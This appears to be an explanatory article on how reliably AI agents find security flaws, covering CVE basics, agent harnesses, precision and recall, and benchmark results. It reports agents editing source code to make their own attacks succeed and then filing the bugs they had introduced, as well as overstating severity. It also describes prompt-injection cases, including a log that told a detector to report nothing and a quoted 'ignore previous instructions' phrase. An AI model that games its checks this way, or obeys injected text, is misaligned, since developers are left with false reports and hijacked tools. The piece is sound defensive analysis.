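# How reliably AI agents find their own security vulnerabilities, and why their knowledge trails new attacks

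## Vulnerabilities, agents and training cutoffs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can read files, execute commands and act on the results. Programmers use agents to write code, look for security flaws in it and suggest repairs. Often one agent does all of this on the same project, so it reviews code it wrote itself. A flaw may be in that code, in the agent's permissions on the machine, or in the model, which hostile text can mislead. How far a programmer can rely on the agent depends on where the flaw is and whether it became public before or after the model's training.

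### What a vulnerability is

A website might store visitors' comments and copy them, unchanged, into the page that every later visitor's browser loads. If a comment contains a small program, each of those browsers will run it, because nothing in the page marks that text as a stranger's comment. The program might copy the cookie that identifies a logged-in user and send it to the attacker. If that user is the site's administrator, the attacker may then be able to act as administrator.

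Security people call this stored cross-site scripting. According to *CWE-79*, an entry in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, the standard fix is to encode the text on output, so that the browser displays a character such as "<" instead of treating it as the start of a command. Deleting suspicious characters works less well, because a filter that strips "<" also turns "<3" into "3". The right encoding depends on where the text appears, since encoding meant for the body of a page does not work inside a script. A fix can therefore look correct but leave the page vulnerable, which matters for anyone who takes an agent's advice on fixes.

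The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means someone can read or change what they should not, or stop the product from working. CVE is the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Each identifier in it refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*.

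Its sister catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of mistake. Many CVE records can involve the same type, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The comment flaw in a particular blogging program can get its own CVE number, while the general mistake of putting visitors' text into pages without neutralising it is CWE-79.

Two of the CVE rules exclude some of the security risks that involve agents. Products that were never publicly available should get no CVE numbers, so a flaw that an agent leaves in a company's internal tool will normally never appear in the catalogue. The rules also count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those defaults. A programmer who follows the manual to switch off an agent's confirmation prompts takes a real risk, but the catalogue will probably have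 no entry for it.

Whoever finds a flaw usually warns the supplier privately, the supplier gets an embargo period to prepare a fix, and then the flaw becomes public. The CVE Program does not require this sequence. A security advisory published with the disclosure tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do. A patch is the change that removes the flaw, usually by changing the code, although the remedy can also be to remove a feature entirely, according to NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database. A flaw can have a CVE number before it has a patch.

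Long before language models, programmers had tools to look for such flaws. Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. A rule for the comment page might trace the visitor's text from the form to the finished page and raise an alarm if the text is never encoded along the way. Dynamic analysis runs the program and monitors its behavior. MITRE notes that static tools find problems in code but not in design. If the designers forgot that only administrators should delete comments, the site can still be insecure even when every line of code is correct.

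### Models, scaffolds and cutoffs

On its own, a language model takes in text, produces text and stops. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes an agent as observing the current state, choosing an action, carrying it out and reasoning over the result before the next step. In a review of the comment page, the model might first write a request to open a file. The surrounding software opens the file and returns the text. The model then writes a request for a search, or for a test that posts a hostile comment. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

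That surrounding software is called the scaffold. It holds the model's standing instructions, describes the available tools, executes the model's requests and controls how much of the earlier work the model sees again. The term is not yet used consistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the scaffolding (instructions and tool descriptions) from the harness, which runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and gives Claude Code, the company's coding product, as an example. The broader sense is more convenient. Anthropic adds that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, so a score for one pairing is weak evidence of how the same model would perform in other software.

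A training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. If a supplier publishes an advisory after that date, the model won't have information about the flaw unless a person or tool provides the advisory. The cutoff applies to the model rather than the whole agent, whose scaffold may include web search or a vulnerability database.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds invisible text telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system may comply.

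### Whose vulnerabilities

Surveys of this field tend to separate the security of AI agents from the use of agents in security work. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this, and Nie and colleagues similarly distinguish agents as tools from agents as targets of attack. An agent that looks for its own vulnerabilities fits both categories, but "its own" can mean at least three things.

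An agent's own vulnerabilities can mean flaws in code the agent wrote. If the agent built the comment page, the missing encoding step is an ordinary software flaw, except that the agent introduced it. The agent can read the file, run the page, post a hostile comment to see whether the browser executes it, and fix the flaw by editing a few lines. Whether a model goes easier on its own work has to be tested experimentally.

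It can also mean flaws in the software, tools and permissions the agent runs on. In June 2026 GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, recorded one in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors. Versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded certain template files from any project the user opened, and those files could override or extend the agent's standing instructions. An attacker only had to put such files in a project and wait for someone to open it. According to an August 2026 GCVE record, a prompt injection in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0 could get past the consent check on the tool that runs commands.

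An agent inside such software may be unable to read the scaffold's source code and may lack permission to change it. It mostly needs to know that this version has this flaw, and a model whose training cutoff came before the flaw was disclosed won't know that. Permission settings are even harder for the agent to judge, because a setting that is dangerous on one machine may be sensible on another.

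Lastly, the model itself is susceptible to hostile input, and an agent can't fix this by correcting a line of code. According to David C, a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for this weakness (prompt injection), advises developers to run the same test several times, because a model's answers vary, and to test again whenever they change the model or its weights (the numbers that training sets).

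Another difficulty is that the agent searches for the flaw using the part that has it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives an early example. Someone asked the model to inspect a log and judge whether an injection had taken place. The hostile text in the log included a line telling the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the model answered that no injection had taken place. GPT-3 is very old and this is a single exchange, so it doesn't show how often a current model would fail this way. A reviewer of the comment page would face this problem only if somebody planted instructions in the code.

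So a good result on one of these need not carry over to the others. An agent might reliably find an unencoded comment in its own code, lack information about last month's advisory for its scaffold, and follow a hidden instruction in the file it is reviewing. Real attacks can also involve more than one of these problems. Both GCVE records above are listed under prompt injection, but they describe flaws in particular versions of products, and the later versions leave the model just as susceptible to injected instructions. The harm that can result depends on the system around the model. According to MITRE, a chatbot might produce offensive text, while a model that can execute code might run the attacker's program.

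### What counts as new

Claims that agents cannot handle new attacks are similarly ambiguous, because most vulnerabilities are new only in the sense that nobody had noticed them before. CIRCL's *CWE-79*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 68,912 records of cross-site scripting. The page draws on several databases and probably counts many flaws more than once, but the argument would hold even if the true number were much smaller. Each flaw was new when it was disclosed, but it belonged to a type that MITRE had described long before. A model that has learned the type has a fair chance of recognising such a flaw in code it can read, regardless of when the flaw was disclosed. However, it cannot recall that version 2.3 of some library contains a flaw disclosed after its training cutoff.

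A new variant of a known attack is a harder case. MITRE lists seven narrower variants of cross-site scripting, such as scripts in error messages or in the attributes of page elements, which all share the same underlying weakness. The number of possible prompt injection variants has no obvious limit. When the attack first became known, Riley Goodside, who had published the early examples, proposed wrapping untrusted text in quotation marks of a fixed format. Willison records that Brian Mastenbrook soon found a wording that still seemed to get through. A filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" also fails, because an attacker can always rephrase.

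Some attacks are of a type that nobody has described before. Prompt injection was one in September 2022, when Willison proposed the name. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses had no entry for it until November 2024, more than two years later, following a submission that June.

New types of attack tend to resemble old ones, which helps up to a point. Willison saw at once that prompt injection resembled SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, and Willison hoped for a similar fix in language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C goes further and calls the comparison dangerous, because people who accept it expect a fix that does not exist. A model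 that reasons by analogy from older attacks could make the same mistake, recognising the danger but recommending the wrong fix.

Code can also become vulnerable without being changed. The CVE Program recognizes this possibility, citing cryptographic methods that faster computers have made insecure. A model trained mostly on data from before such a change could keep recommending the old method.

### Recall and precision

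Measuring how reliably an agent finds vulnerabilities requires both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the agent reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities rather than false alarms. Both are needed because either is easy to raise on its own. An agent that reports every function in a program has perfect recall, but its reports don't help anyone tell which functions are vulnerable, while an agent could get perfect precision by reporting a single blatant flaw and might miss nearly all the others.

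Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. An agent with 70% recall finds 7 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on only 5% of the 990 sound functions, it produces about 50 false alarms. The programmer then has to check about 57 reports to find the 7 real flaws, a precision of about 12%. The other 3 flaws go unreported.

The low figure comes mostly from how rare the flaws are. If *p* is the share of functions with a flaw, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

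precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% for half the reports to be real. For convenience, a researcher might instead test the same agent on 1,000 functions, half of them flawed. It would find 350 of the 500 flaws and raise 25 false alarms, for a precision of 93%, even though the agent had not improved. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common flaws were in the code tested.

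Results also vary from run to run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time succeeds in all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. On the same assumption, it succeeds at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, so running a review three times and combining the reports will catch more flaws. The combined reports will also contain more false alarms for someone to read.

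## How agents search code and check what they find

Open WebUI is an open-source program for chatting with AI models in a browser. Users can save prompts, which colleagues can insert into a chat by typing a slash and a short command. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64495*, the official record of the flaw, versions up to 0.6.34 put the prompt's text into the page without sanitizing it when the "Insert Prompt as Rich Text" setting was on. Anyone with permission to create prompts could save one containing a script, which would run when another user inserted the prompt.

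This is stored cross-site scripting, as on the comment page. OSV's *GHSA-w7xj-8fx7-wfch* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it 8.7 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could take over accounts and run code remotely. Corgea's copy of the advisory, *Open WebUI vulnerable to Stored DOM XSS via prompts*, places the mistake in a single line of code, line 348 of the file RichTextInput.svelte, which assigns the prompt's text to innerHTML, a property whose contents the browser treats as page code.

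Most web programmers would quickly spot the problem if they saw that line. An agent reviewing Open WebUI starts with the whole repository, meaning all of the project's files, and nobody tells it where to look.

### From the repository to one line

An agent usually begins a search by listing the files, reading the documentation and working out what the program does, who uses it and what each user may do. For Open WebUI, the agent should note that one user's text can appear in another user's browser. That text crosses what security people call a trust boundary, because data from someone with few rights reaches someone who may have many. An agent that misses this could mistake RichTextInput.svelte for an ordinary text editor and not examine it further.

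An agent will leave much of a large project unread because the code is many times longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare estimates in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of what there is to examine before the window fills. Agents can end up in the wrong files even when they have a description of the flaw. In *VulnGym*, a test on known vulnerabilities, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 347 failures on the hardest cases. In 93 of them, the agent named the wrong file for both ends of the attack.

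Next the agent looks for entry points, the places where outside input comes in, such as web forms, uploaded files and messages from other programs. In Open WebUI, the attacker's text enters when a user saves a prompt, but the attack happens later, when someone else types the slash command. If the agent starts from the form, it sees the program store text, which is harmless in itself. Starting from innerHTML means working backwards from a dangerous operation to find out who controls the text. Agents seem to find working backwards harder. In 80 of the failures that Ji and colleagues examined, the agent had located the dangerous operation but not the entry point, compared with 32 in which it had located the entry point but not the dangerous operation.

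Then the agent needs a hypothesis, preferably a specific one. In this case, the hypothesis might be that a user with permission to create prompts can store code that runs in the browser of anyone who inserts the prompt. Cloudflare found that a model searched without focus when told only to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The model did much better when Cloudflare named one type of flaw, one function and the trust boundary around it.

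Ordinary coding agents also pursue one hypothesis at a time, which suits building a feature or fixing a bug. An agent searching Open WebUI this way might spend its whole session checking whether one user can read another's chats and never examine the prompts. Cloudflare saw models drift toward types of attack that had already produced findings, so an early success can narrow the rest of the search.

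The agent can test the hypothesis by reading the code and tracing the prompt's path. The prompt goes from the form into storage, then to the second user's browser, through the function that replaces the slash command with the prompt's text, and into innerHTML. At every step, the agent has to check whether anything encodes the text or strips the code out of it. It also has to notice the rich-text setting, because the flaw does not arise without it.

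These steps are in different files, and the agent has to keep track of them all. When the context window fills up, the scaffold typically compresses the earlier work into a summary, which is called compaction. The summary might mention that the program stores prompts but omit that nothing cleans them. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes sessions in which the window filled after about an hour and the model lost track of bugs it had already found.

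An agent looking for the Open WebUI flaw can search the code for the word "innerHTML", but many flaws have no such word to search for. If the program let any logged-in user delete any prompt, for example, the function that deletes prompts would look normal but lack a line comparing the user with the prompt's owner. Ji and colleagues count a missing check as a place where a vulnerability takes effect, as they do an unsafe command. To find a missing check, the agent has to work out what the code should contain, perhaps by noticing that the function for editing prompts does make the comparison. It can also wrongly report a check as missing when the check is in a file it never opened.

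### Trying the attack

An agent that can run the program can test the attack instead of relying on reading the code. It could start a copy of Open WebUI 0.6.34, turn on the setting and create two accounts. From the first account it would save a prompt containing harmless code that changes the page's title, and from the second it would insert that prompt. If the title changes, the attack works. The same attack should fail on version 0.6.35, which contains the fix.

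Browsers do not run an ordinary script tag inserted through innerHTML, but they do run some other inserted code, such as code set to run when an image fails to load. An agent that tried only the script tag would see nothing happen and might dismiss a real flaw.

Still, running the attack has made agents' reports much more useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that only months earlier, open-source projects mostly saw AI-generated security reports as a nuisance, because a plausible but wrong report takes far more work to check than to produce. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* adds that Mozilla's early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave too many false alarms to use at scale. Reports improved once agents could create and run their own test cases, because suspected bugs that agents can't reproduce no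 longer have to reach a developer.

A test can also succeed without showing a real vulnerability. To be sound, it must leave the program's code unchanged and cross the trust boundary. Cloudflare found agents editing the source code to make their attack work, then reporting the bug they had just introduced. Other agents wrote tests showing only that a command for executing programs executes programs. On Open WebUI, an agent could save and insert the prompt from the same account, which would show only that users can attack themselves.

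Finally, the agent writes its report. For Open WebUI, it should give the affected versions, the setting, the permission the attacker needs and what the victim has to do, because these affect how urgent the fix is. Models often get the urgency wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings. Cloudflare complained that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that reports hedged with words such as "possibly" greatly outnumber the solid ones.

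### Dividing the search among many agents

Several companies have responded by giving each step to a different agent. They call the scaffold that coordinates these agents a harness.

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has a system called the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH). Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes its five stages. An agent first maps the code, identifies the type of software and marks what to skip, and a person reviews this map before the process continues. Other agents then search every file in scope for entry points, which reduces the risk of missing a relevant file. For each entry point, another agent collects the related permission checks and sanitization functions from across the project.

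Agents form hypotheses only after this, with different agents assigned to different types of flaw. Some look for access-control problems, such as a missing permission check, while others follow dangerous data flows, the category that includes the Open WebUI flaw. This division should help them find missing checks, since an agent that works only on access control examines who may use every entry point. In the last stage, several agents assess each hypothesis, using a setting that makes their reasoning more varied, and another agent labels it confirmed, disproven or rejected.

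Mandiant also gives the agents rules written by its own consultants, arranged by programming language, framework and type of vulnerability. PentesterLab, a company that teaches code review, has doubts about copying human practice so closely. PentesterLab (2026) argues that agents can read more code and try stranger ideas than a person can, and that a familiar procedure may waste some of that advantage. But it praises asking agents for hypotheses instead of a finished list of vulnerabilities.

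Over ten months, AVDH scanned tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. Mandiant says it found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days while investigating a theft of corporate code. Its work on web extensions and open-source projects has led to 12 CVE numbers so far, and about as many more are in disclosure. These are Google's own figures, and they come from different pieces of work, so dividing one by another would not give a success rate. To grade the harness, Mandiant wrote new code with deliberate flaws, since models may have memorised the answers to public tests.

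Cloudflare's harness splits the search more finely. Its mapping agents describe the program and draw up tasks, each pairing one type of attack with one part of the code. About fifty "hunter" agents then work at the same time. On Open WebUI, one hunter might look only for script injection in the prompt feature, so pursuing that hypothesis would not keep the others from being investigated. If a hunter finds something interesting outside its task, it can start a sibling agent to investigate it.

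The harness saves each finding to a database immediately so that compaction can't erase it, and it keeps every agent's context window less than a quarter full. It also divides the repository into a grid of areas and attack types and sends more hunters wherever coverage seems thin. When the harness finds a flaw in a shared library, tracing agents check whether an outsider's input can reach it in each program that uses the library.

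A separate validator, which cannot file findings of its own, then re-reads the code and tries to disprove the finding. Ordinary software also checks that the cited files exist, and the hunter has to supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on unmodified code. Findings that survive go to a second system, running on a different model, which merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw on Cloudflare's live systems. Cloudflare says the validator catches a lot of noise that hunters would miss if they checked their own work. The validator can differ from the hunter in prompt, model and task at once, so Cloudflare's account does not show which difference is responsible.

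Requiring a demonstration raises precision but probably lowers recall somewhat. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake, yet demonstrating some real flaws takes equipment that the agent lacks. Its agents can request what is missing, and they did so 25,472 times across 128 repositories. One asked for a machine running FreeBSD to confirm an attack. When a person supplies the missing piece, a new attempt begins, but until then a real flaw may remain among the unproven findings. Cloudflare also connected Semgrep, a well-known static analysis tool, but the agents hunting for flaws never used it in a month of runs.

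By June 2026 the harness had produced these totals:

| Point in the process | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the hunters | 20,799 |
| Candidates that survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Pool after findings from another harness joined them | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
| Findings set aside as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Findings sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

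About 58% of the raw candidates survived, leaving 12,057 findings that an agent had failed to disprove. That share doesn't measure the harness's precision, because failing to disprove a finding doesn't confirm it, and some of the other candidates were duplicates or needed a person to reproduce them. Cloudflare also tunes the hunters to over-report. It has a commercial interest in the results because it now sells a service that grew out of this harness.

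A full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and the longest took just over 14. Cloudflare therefore runs full scans periodically and recommends smaller harnesses for checking individual changes. Mozilla intends to have its agents check all new Firefox code automatically before it enters the project, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*.

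### What people still check by hand

None of these companies lets the agents make the final decision. Mandiant's consultants reproduce every confirmed attack, look for any protection the agents overlooked, and discard any finding that fails these checks. At Cloudflare, a person must review each fix before it goes in. The company began requiring this after several model-written patches fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

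The amount of work left for people varies greatly with the code. Axios reports that Palo Alto Networks tested three recent models on its own products and saw a false positive rate of about 30%. If that rate is the share of reports that were wrong, about 70% were correct, and that share rose as the company adapted the model to its environment. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, said that Mythos reported one low-severity bug in curl, several false alarms and an issue the project considered insignificant.

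Part of the difference may come from the programming language. Cloudflare saw more false alarms in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, and curl is written in C. If curl has few vulnerabilities left, that could also help explain the results, because false alarms make up a larger share of reports when real flaws are rare.

Anthropic has published the largest manual check of agents' findings so far. Project Glasswing is its programme with about 50 partner organisations to secure widely used software using Mythos. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update, reports on Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094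 (62.4%) were high or critical.

Precision was high for the findings that people checked, much higher than curl's experience would suggest. But those made up under 8% of everything flagged, and all came from the group that the model rated most serious, so the 90.6% precision is little evidence about the roughly 16,800 findings outside that group. Anthropic projects that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, which assumes that the unchecked findings among the 6,202 in the group resemble the checked ones.

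Checking and repair took far longer than discovery. By the same date, Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some of that delay was normal, because many of the reports were recent and the usual disclosure period is 90 days, but several maintainers asked the company to slow down. The partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic does not say how many reports the partners had to reject, and it has an interest in the model's reputation.

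OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a similar project called Patch the Planet, which began on June 22, 2026. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* reports that the project covered 19 open-source projects in its first week and produced 64 proposed code changes (pull requests). Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it, so the pull requests came only from findings that passed expert review. The models' precision can't be calculated without the number of raw findings.

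### What the counts leave out

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement, which compares this with 22 security-sensitive bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find for Firefox 148. Mozilla had to fix the bugs itself, so it had less reason than a model's seller to inflate the number. But the total depends on whether one counts vulnerabilities or CVEs, since Mozilla's advisory grouped the 271 into 41 CVEs, according to Tech Trenches.

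The larger problem is that nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Firefox contained. If there were 300, Mythos found about 90% of them, and if there were 3,000, it found 9%. The count and the precision would be the same either way. People and older tools had missed some of the bugs for up to 20 years. The bugs were also there when Opus 4.6 examined the browser, although it may not have searched the same parts.

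The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Any given version of the code surely has a finite number of defects. Defenders may turn out to be able to find them all, but fixing 271 bugs doesn't prove it. Cloudflare is more cautious and refuses to give a recall figure for its harness because no complete list of the bugs in a real codebase exists. Instead, it checks whether repeated runs keep finding new bugs, and they do. A single run of its earlier, simpler tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and these tended to be the easier ones to find.

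Vulnerability counts also rise when people search harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 organisations because Epoch knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models. The counts jump when Mythos appears, which is evidence that the model helped. But those organisations had also joined a programme to look for vulnerabilities, and a bigger search finds more with any tool. Counts also don't measure danger, since attackers used only about 1% of the CVEs from 2025, according to a VulnCheck finding cited by Tech Trenches.

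Effort and method can greatly affect how many vulnerabilities agents find. In an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave 45 Mythos agents their own machines and a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had other Mythos agents search assigned parts of the code independently. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities, and the independent agents found 21.

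The gap is smaller than it looks because the coordinated agents processed 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. About half of the coordinated agents' findings were also outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic says, the two methods found a comparable number of vulnerabilities per token. An agent also decided which findings were valid, so the 266 are less certain than findings that a person has reproduced.

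Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, and Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other. The overlap also allows a rough guess at how many flaws remained. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two searches find *a* and *b* vulnerabilities, with *c* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *c*.

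The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinated ones about 133 in the core directories, with 12 found by both, so *N* is roughly 21 × 133 / 12, or about 230. Together the two searches found about 142, which would leave about 90 undiscovered. The formula assumes that each search is equally likely to find any of the vulnerabilities. Two searches with the same model probably both favour the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The coordinated agents were also still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which would be unlikely if few were left.

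### When different models search the same code

The overlap between models from different companies can be smaller still. The security company Echo tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same search instructions and validation process. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct issues remained.

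Only one of the 121 issues was found by all three models. Another 20 were found by two models, and the remaining 100 by just one. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the most on one project. GLM-5.3, whose search cost about $22 compared with $303 for Mythos, found issues that both other models missed.

Counting an issue once for every model that reported it gives 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 reports, or about 48 per model. On average, each model found about 39% of the 121 issues. Their average recall on the code as a whole must be lower, because the 121 exclude everything that all three models missed.

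Echo calls these "potential" issues, and some may be false alarms that its process failed to remove. False alarms are especially likely to come from one model alone, so they would make the overlap look smaller than it is. Even so, if half of the 100 single-model findings were false, the ceiling would rise only to about 44%. Three projects are a small sample, and Echo's business benefits from the message that finding and fixing flaws is difficult, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

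Some of the disagreement between Echo's three models may also be ordinary variation between runs. Cloudflare saw that two runs of one model can differ. PentesterLab describes a test by another security company, Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models.

The models also disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low. Overall, the models rated 55 issues high or critical, and testing confirmed 31 of them as high. Someone who fixed only the issues that one model rated critical would spend time on the wrong ones and miss flaws.

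For a programmer, all this limits what a clean report can mean. Suppose there is an even chance that a piece of code contains a particular flaw, and the agent finds such flaws 40% of the time, roughly the ceiling in Echo's comparison. If it reports nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 38%.

That is only slightly reassuring. Three clean reports would lower the chance that a flaw remains to about 18% if each search missed flaws independently, but searches by the same model are not independent. Anthropic found that agents built on one model often make the same choices. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. A model may overlook the same flaw every time because of how it reads code, so running a second model is likely to add more than rerunning the first, and an attacker may already be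 using that second model.

An agent sometimes reports no flaws because its search failed. Cloudflare found that an error from the model's provider can arrive as ordinary text, and the harness then records the task as completed with no findings. Its harness now reruns the task whenever a hunter reports nothing. A programmer with a single agent can at least ask which files it opened, which types of flaw it looked for and which attacks it tried to run, then check the answers against the agent's log. If the agent never opened RichTextInput.svelte, the lack of findings about Open WebUI's prompts is not evidence that they are safe.

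## How often agents find known vulnerabilities in tests

No real program comes with a complete list of its vulnerabilities, so researchers test agents on flaws already found and fixed. They give the agent a copy of the program from before the fix and check whether it reports the known flaw. Scores range from near zero to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers tell the agent at the start and what they count as finding the flaw.

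### Answer keys built from fixes

Software projects keep a history of their changes, so anyone with access can retrieve the code from just before and just after a confirmed vulnerability was fixed. A good reviewer should report Open WebUI's flaw in the earlier copy but not in the later one.

This answer key covers only one flaw. If the agent reports something else, the researcher can't tell from the key whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw nobody had noticed. Such tests are therefore much better at measuring recall than precision. The key can also be wrong, because some fixes are incomplete and leave the flaw in the "fixed" copy, and others change files unrelated to the flaw.

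Researchers can build tests of very different difficulty from the same flaw. They could show the model only the function containing Open WebUI's unsafe line and ask whether it is vulnerable. They could instead give the agent the code change that introduced the line, as a reviewer would see it before accepting it. In a harder test, the agent gets the entire repository, perhaps with a type of weakness to look for. Researchers could also describe the flaw in full and ask for a working attack.

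### Telling the flawed version from the fixed one

*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) tested whether models could recognize a vulnerable function without having to search for it. The test used 200 CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Lu and Lagaisse extracted 263 pairs from the fixes, each containing the flawed and fixed versions of a function. The models saw one function at a time and labeled it vulnerable or not.

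Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model flags the flawed version but not the fixed one. A model that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero.

Without this measure, some results would have looked excellent. LineVul, an older detector designed for this job, flagged at least one vulnerable function in all 200 CVEs after training on a dataset called Devign. Its pairwise accuracy was zero because it flagged nearly every function. Only about 2% of its reports were right, which is also the share of functions in the test labeled vulnerable (263 of 13,326).

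Four open-weight language models, which anyone can download, did little better. The best, Mistral-Small-24B with a few worked examples in its prompt, flagged a vulnerable function in 46% of the CVEs but got only 5.75% of the pairs right.

Random guessing would label both functions correctly in about 25% of pairs. The models scored far lower, which suggests that they usually gave both versions the same label. The two versions can look almost identical, and one of the Linux fixes added only an asterisk. The old code measured the size of a pointer (a memory address) instead of the data stored there, which could corrupt the program's memory.

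Lu and Lagaisse also found that specialised detectors did badly outside the dataset they had trained on. They measured this with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a single number that is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The LineVul detector scored 94.5% when trained and tested on Juliet, a collection of artificial examples. The same trained detector scored 10.7% on BigVul, which contains real flaws from open-source projects.

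These results probably understate what current agents can do. All four language models date from before May 2025, and they had no tools, so they couldn't search other files for code that made up for a missing check. Pairwise accuracy still matters to programmers who use agents for repairs, because an agent that gives the same verdict before and after a fix can't confirm that the fix worked.

### Airbnb's own past flaws

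An agent that reviews pull requests can look at the rest of the code while it judges a change. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested such agents on past vulnerabilities at Airbnb, where both work. The vulnerabilities had been reported through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and by hired penetration testers and the company's own engineers. Because the flaws were in the company's own code, the models are less likely to have seen the answers in training than with public CVEs.

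One test used 40 pull requests that had each introduced a flaw. For each flaw, a language model proposed the pull request that introduced it, and a researcher checked the choice. The researchers left out flaws that took several changes to create, such as faulty code that stayed switched off until a later pull request turned it on. The other test used 49 snapshots of the code repository, each from just before a fix.

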